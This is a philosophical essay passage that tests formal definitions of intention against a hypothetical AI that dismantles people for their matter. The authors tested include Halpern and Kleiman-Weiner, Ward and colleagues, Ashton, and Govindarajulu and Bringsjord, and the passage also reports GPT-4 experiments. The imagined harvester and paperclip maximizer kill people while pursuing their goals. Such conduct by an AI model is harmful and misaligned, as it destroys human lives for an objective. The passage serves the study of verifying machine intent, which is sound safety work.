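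Their basic idea is that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. More exactly, suppose the agent does *a*, and let REF(*a*) be the reference set, the alternatives with which we compare *a*. The agent intends to affect the variables in a set O if O is part of some set O′ for which

E[u | *a*] ≤ max E[u | *a′*, with O′ fixed at the values *a* would give it],

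where the maximum is over every *a′* in REF(*a*), and no smaller part of O′ satisfies the inequality. In words, if the variables in O′ were going to turn out the same way anyway, some alternative would be at least as good as *a*. The condition about smaller sets, called minimality, excludes variables that contribute nothing.

Under a second definition, an agent intends a particular value of a variable if it intends to affect the variable, it thinks the value possible, and no other possible value has a higher expected score. So a surgeon who performs a risky lung operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but intends only survival, even if the patient dies. In the harvesting models below, death is the only possible result of the machine's plan, so the first definition alone determines whether the machine intends it.

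In a one-step model, a machine can either dismantle a woman for the matter in her body, which kills her, or do nothing. The matter is worth 62 points, dismantling her subtracts 10, and her death does not affect the score. Dismantling is worth 62 − 10 = 52, and doing nothing is worth 0. If we guarantee her death whatever the machine does, doing nothing still yields no matter, so dismantling is still better, 52 to 0. If we guarantee the matter instead, doing nothing is better, 62 to 52. The matter alone therefore satisfies the inequality. The matter and the death together also satisfy it, but that set is not minimal, so the machine intends to get the matter but does not intend to kill her.

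This result depends on the exact wording of the minimality condition. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) restates it so that we compare O′ only with smaller sets that still contain O. To test the death under that version, we would start with the death, add the matter to satisfy the inequality, and then be unable to remove the death. The machine would then intend the death, and agents would generally intend the side effects they foresee. Ashton does not draw this conclusion, so the original wording is safer.

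The definition also covers a machine that wants people's atoms and wants to stop them from building a rival. If the woman's death is worth *v* points to the machine for preventing a rival, dismantling her is worth 52 + *v*. When *v* is 10 or less, doing nothing is at least as good as dismantling her if the matter is guaranteed, so the machine does not intend her death. When *v* is 20, dismantling her is worth 72, while doing nothing is worth 62 with the matter guaranteed, 20 with the death guaranteed and 82 with both. The machine then intends both, because doing nothing is at least as good only when both are guaranteed. A machine can therefore benefit from a death without intending it, provided the benefit is no greater than the points it loses by dismantling the person. This seems reasonable, because such a machine would have no reason to kill her if someone gave it the same amount of matter.

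### A machine that can process only the dead

Now suppose the machine can process only dead bodies. Killing the woman subtracts 2 points and processing her body subtracts 8, so the whole plan still scores 52. Killing her without processing her scores −2, and trying to process her alive scores −8. But if we guarantee her death, the machine can skip the killing and process the body for a score of 62 − 8 = 54. Since 54 is more than 52, the machine intends her death.

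We get this answer only if the reference set includes processing without killing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller choose the set and suggest that doing nothing is often a natural choice. One of their examples shows why they don't always include every alternative. A philanthropist who cares equally about schools and clinics chooses a programme that supports five schools and four clinics over one that supports two schools and five clinics. The definition implies that he intends to support only the schools if we compare his choice with every alternative, but both schools and clinics if we compare it with doing nothing.

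Comparing the killing only with doing nothing gives the wrong answer. If her death is guaranteed, doing nothing is still worth 0, so the test implies that the machine does not intend to kill her, even though it kills her in order to process her. We can correct this by adding a variable for whether the machine processes her. If both her death and the processing are guaranteed, the machine gets its matter even by doing nothing. Guaranteeing only one of them is not enough, so the test now implies that the machine intends both. But if adding a variable can change the answer, we need to know which variables belong in the model.

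### Dividing the event into variables

The one-step and two-step models should give different results when they describe different machines, only one of which can use a living body. But both kinds of model can also describe the same machine, and then the difference in results is a problem.

Suppose the machine first opens the woman's body, which kills her and takes 2 points off its score, and then strips out the matter, which takes off another 8. One modeller calls the first stage "killing" and makes the second stage depend on her being dead. This is the two-step model again, so the machine intends her death. Another modeller makes the second stage depend on her body being open and treats her death as a separate effect of opening it. Guaranteeing her death would not help the machine in this model, because it would still have to open the body, so it intends to open her body but not to kill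 her. A third modeller thinks that being taken apart and dying are the same event and uses one variable for both. If that event were guaranteed, the machine would get everything it wants without losing any points, so it intends the death.

| Model | Value of the plan | Best alternative with the death guaranteed | Does the machine intend the death? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, with death as a by-product | 52 | 0, by doing nothing | No |
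| Two steps, the second requiring a dead body | 52 | 54, by skipping the first step | Yes |
| Two steps, the second requiring an open body | 52 | 0, by doing nothing | No |
| One variable for being taken apart and dying | 52 | 62, by doing nothing | Yes |

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner notice the same problem in a trolley case. An agent diverts a trolley onto a loop of track where a man's body will stop it before it reaches five other people. The agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him if the model has separate variables for his being hit and his dying, but does intend to kill him if the model uses one variable for both. They conclude that intention is "very much model dependent", and suggest using one variable when the agent cannot even imagine hitting the man without killing him.

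So the closeness problem returns in the choice of variables. We can use the definition to find what the machine intends only after deciding whether dismantling and death are separate, which was the disputed question. The appeal to imagination resembles Bennett's appeal to what the plain man finds inconceivable, except that it depends on what the agent can imagine. A superintelligence could easily imagine a mind surviving as a copy after the body was gone, so its model would have separate variables for dismantling and death, and it would not intend the death. A less imaginative machine that did the same thing would intend it, and it is hard to see why a better imagination should make the killing easier to justify.

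One could instead use the machine's own variables, which would make the choice less arbitrary. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (2024) gives this approach some support, arguing that we can understand what a person intends by her action only if we refer to the same causal model as she does. But a machine that recorded people only as feedstock would have no variable for death, and its designers could affect what it counted as intending by changing how it described the world.

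Logicians face a similar difficulty, because a logic that requires agents to intend everything equivalent to what they intend gives them far too many intentions. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) therefore rejects this requirement, even when the equivalence is necessary or the agent believes it holds. On such a logic, a machine could intend to take a woman apart without intending to kill her, even if one could not happen without the other. This agrees with the strict reading. It does not refute FitzPatrick, because he relies on one thing constituting another, not merely on equivalence, but he would have to add his principle to the logic.

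### Causing a death in particular circumstances

Ward and colleagues use a similar comparison but make it more precise about when an agent intends an outcome. Let π be the policy that the agent follows, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and let π̂ be an alternative policy. A setting is a complete list of the facts outside the agent's control. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes O in a given setting if there is a set of outcomes Y that includes O, and a set of settings W that includes the given one, for which

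E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed, in the settings W, at the values π would give it],

and we cannot make either Y or W any smaller. (They allow a different set of settings for each variable in Y.) Here the model represents the agent's own beliefs about cause and effect.

Suppose the machine can process only dead bodies, and a pandemic might kill the woman on the day the machine plans to kill her. It kills her because it cannot tell whether the disease would have done so anyway. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it intentionally causes her death only in the settings where she would otherwise have lived. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model. They object that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's second definition lacks this property. For example, a video recommender may get its highest score when a user falls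 asleep with the app running. The recommender cannot make that happen, but under the second definition it intends this outcome because it is the best possible one.

They also prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the causal graph has a path from the agent's decision through the outcome to the agent's utility. In the one-step model, an arrow leads from dismantling to death, but none leads from death to anything the machine values, so we can tell without any arithmetic that it does not intend the death. In the two-step model, the path runs from killing to death to usable matter to utility.

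A path from death to utility is not always enough for intent. Suppose we change the one-step machine so that it loses 5 points for each death. There is now an arrow from death to utility, and dismantling the woman is worth 47. If her death were guaranteed either way, doing nothing would be worth −5, so the machine would still prefer to dismantle her and therefore does not intend the death. It accepts the penalty in order to get the matter.

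*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts this definition and applies it to the design of an algorithm. An outcome is intentional at the design level if the algorithm is structured as it is in order to cause that outcome. Equipment designed to find and catch people would meet this condition for catching them, but not for killing them unless some part of the design was included because it kills.

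### Taking people out of the model

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, propose a removal test. They call an effect a mere side effect if the goal would still be achieved after we removed the entities involved in the effect. Let Γ be everything the machine knows about its situation, and let Γ₋f be what remains after we delete every statement that mentions an entity involved in the effect *f*. Then *f* at time t₁ is a means to *g* at time t₂ if

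t₁ < t₂, Γ ⊢ *f*(t₁), Γ ⊢ *g*(t₂) and Γ₋f ⊢ not-*g*(t₂),

where ⊢ means "is enough to prove". (This follows their explanation in words, because their printed formula seems to delete the wrong statements.) If a man stands on a side track, we can remove him and the trolley will still miss the people on the main track, so his death is a side effect. If someone pushes him in front of the trolley to stop it, removing him means that the trolley hits them, so his death is a means.

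The result for harvesting depends on how much matter the machine needs and where else it can get it. Suppose it needs a fixed quota of 100 tonnes, and its equipment will take apart a hill and a village of 100 people in the same way however much matter the hill contains. The villagers' bodies weigh 6 tonnes altogether. If the hill contains 120 tonnes, the machine can meet the quota without the villagers, so their deaths are a side effect. If the hill contains only 96 tonnes, the machine needs matter from their bodies to meet the quota, so their deaths are a means.

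This makes some sense, because the machine needs the villagers' bodies only when the hill is too small. The question of how a plan would go if no one were there rests on a similar idea. But the test gives a strange answer when we apply it to one villager at a time. If each villager weighs 60 kilograms, removing one leaves 101.94 tonnes, which is still enough, so each death considered separately is a side effect. We can remove any 33 villagers and still meet the quota, but removing a 34th leaves 99.96 tonnes, which is too little. The deaths of the whole village are therefore a means, but a machine that checked its plan one victim at a time would find nothing wrong with it.

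A paperclip maximizer has no quota, but if we describe its goal as making exactly as many paperclips as the available matter allows, leaving out even one person keeps it from reaching that number. Her death then becomes a means to the goal, even if the machine processes the Earth's whole crust and her body adds almost nothing.

The removal test also cannot distinguish a woman's death from anything else that happens to her. To test whether her death is a means, we delete every statement that mentions her, including those about the matter in her body. But we delete the same statements to test her fear when the machine catches her. If the machine needs her matter, the test therefore counts her fear as a means too, although fear does nothing to produce matter. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their definition becomes unintuitive when two effects involve the same object, as when someone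 breaks a window by hitting it with a bat. In harvesting, the death and the extraction always involve the same body. The test is therefore better at detecting whether the machine uses a person than whether it uses her death, which makes it closer to Quinn's version of the doctrine than to the traditional one.

They also sketch a version for planners that list the conditions each action requires and the effects it adds. An effect is a means to a later result if an action in the plan requires it and a later action produces the result. If only dead bodies can be processed, processing requires death, so death is a means to the paperclips the machine makes afterwards. If the machine can dismantle living people, normally no action in the plan requires death. But if the machine deletes people from its list of possible threats once they are dead, and then begins making paperclips, the death is a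 means to the paperclips under this definition, because deleting a name requires a death and comes before the paperclips. This is so even if the list has nothing to do with making paperclips.

### Including near-certain side effects

Ashton's example of oblique intention is the man who bombs an aircraft for the insurance, in a version from the Law Commission, which reviews English law. Ashton gives the insurance payment a value of 100 and the passengers' deaths a negative value, then shows that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition does not count the deaths as intended. Because English law can treat the man as a murderer anyway, he adds a definition of oblique intention. If an agent does *a* in order to bring about *y*, it obliquely intends a different result *x* if

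P(*x* | *a*) > C or P(*x* | *a*, *y*) > C,

where C is a threshold that the user of the definition chooses, presumably close to 1 for a result that has to be virtually certain.

The second condition covers plans that will probably fail. If the bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live, but they are certain to die if the man gets what he wants. The same applies to a harvesting machine that will probably break down before it reaches anyone. The definition is easier to apply than the others because it does not mention the machine's utility. In all four models in the table, the machine intends the death directly or obliquely. But it also obliquely intends the deaths it foresees from waste heat, so a supporter of the doctrine still has to find out which deaths it intends directly.

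Ashton defines direct intention too, in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*. The agent must have a choice, be able to observe or infer the result, and foresee that its action could cause it. It must also aim at the result, but it can do so implicitly. An implicit aim requires only that another available action *a′* was less likely to cause the result, or

P(*x* | *a′*) < P(*x* | *a*).

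A harvester that could have left people alone therefore directly intends their deaths. By the same condition, the tactical bomber and the man with the bomb also directly intend the deaths they cause, although Ashton uses the man with the bomb as his example of oblique intention. Ashton considers whether the condition is too strong and replies that courts infer aims from actions because they cannot see into a defendant's mind. Such inferences are sensible as evidence, but making them part of the definition removes most of the difference between aiming at a death and foreseeing one.

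Ashton has a further condition for means, under which the harvester may intend the deaths even without an implicit aim. An agent directly intends an intermediate result that its action causes if that result is necessary for something else it intends. If the net-matter argument is right, gaining all the matter in a woman's body requires her death, so on a literal reading the harvester directly intends her death. A strict reader would object that a result can be necessary without helping to achieve the goal. Ashton calls these results "intermediate", which suggests that they must come between the action and the goal, but he does not say whether a death that merely accompanies the dismantling counts.

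*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses a narrower test, under which agents intend the effects without which they would consider their action a failure. The machine would not consider the harvest a failure if someone survived but it still got her matter, so this test gives the same answer as the survival test. The paper also considers a definition under which an agent intends a result if it wants the result, believes that its action might cause it, and acts because of that belief. This definition doesn't explicitly require planning, so it might apply to a trained machine that never compares plans, if we can say that such a machine has beliefs. The paper raises the possibility that calling them beliefs stretches the word too far.

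### Trials and limits

Nobody has applied these definitions to a machine that harvests human bodies. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated two trolley cases with a theorem-proving program. Each death counted as a loss of one point, and an action had to produce a net benefit of more than half a point. The program allowed diverting the trolley from two people towards one. It ruled out pushing a man in front of the trolley, but only because his death would be a means of saving others.

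These trials show that a computer can apply the test to small, fully described cases. The system cannot handle uncertainty, and it omits one condition in the researchers' version of the doctrine, that the agent would rather not act. It also needs the machine's intentions as input. They deny that we can always infer intentions from utilities, since a person may value winning a million dollars without intending to win it. It would therefore be impossible to verify a machine if we had only its observations and actions.

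Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner test their definitions on worked examples. They cite experiments in which more people approved of diverting a trolley when this would save more lives, but these results show what people permit, not whether the definition identifies intentions correctly. They acknowledge that real agents do not have complete probabilities and utilities, and that people may disagree about the right model. Ashton adds that their definition requires a score for combinations that make no sense, such as an insurance payment for a plane that never exploded. The one-step model requires a similar score, for a world in which the machine does nothing and has the matter anyway. We can suppose that the same amount of matter arrives from somewhere else, but then the machine intends to get matter in general, not the matter in this woman's body.

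Ward and colleagues' second definition does not require us to know the machine's utilities. We fix an outcome in the world, and if the machine then changes its policy, that is evidence that it intended the outcome. They applied this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game where the player has to collect a coin. One agent had always found the coin at the end of the level during training. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still went to the end, so getting the coin was not in itself its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places changed its route, so it did intend to get the coin.

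Researchers also tested the language model GPT-4. When they told it to make a user say "banana", it dropped hints about a yellow fruit until the user said the word, and continued if the user said "apple" instead. In another test, a user who feared a heart attack asked about taking aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the definition, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

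In a third, less successful test, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user mentioned already knowing how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped once the user's knowledge was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have led GPT-4 to recognise what the instructions were for or to give more weight to avoiding harm. They also concede that checking every minimal set of outcomes is infeasible, and that it is unclear how far language models are the robust agents with causal models that the definition assumes.

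To find out whether a harvester intended people's deaths, we might tell it that they were already dead and watch whether it changed its plan. A machine that needed to kill people before processing them would skip the killing, while one that could dismantle them alive would carry on as before. But a machine trained to stop whenever anyone mentioned human deaths would also change its plan, and the test would wrongly indicate that it had intended to kill them.
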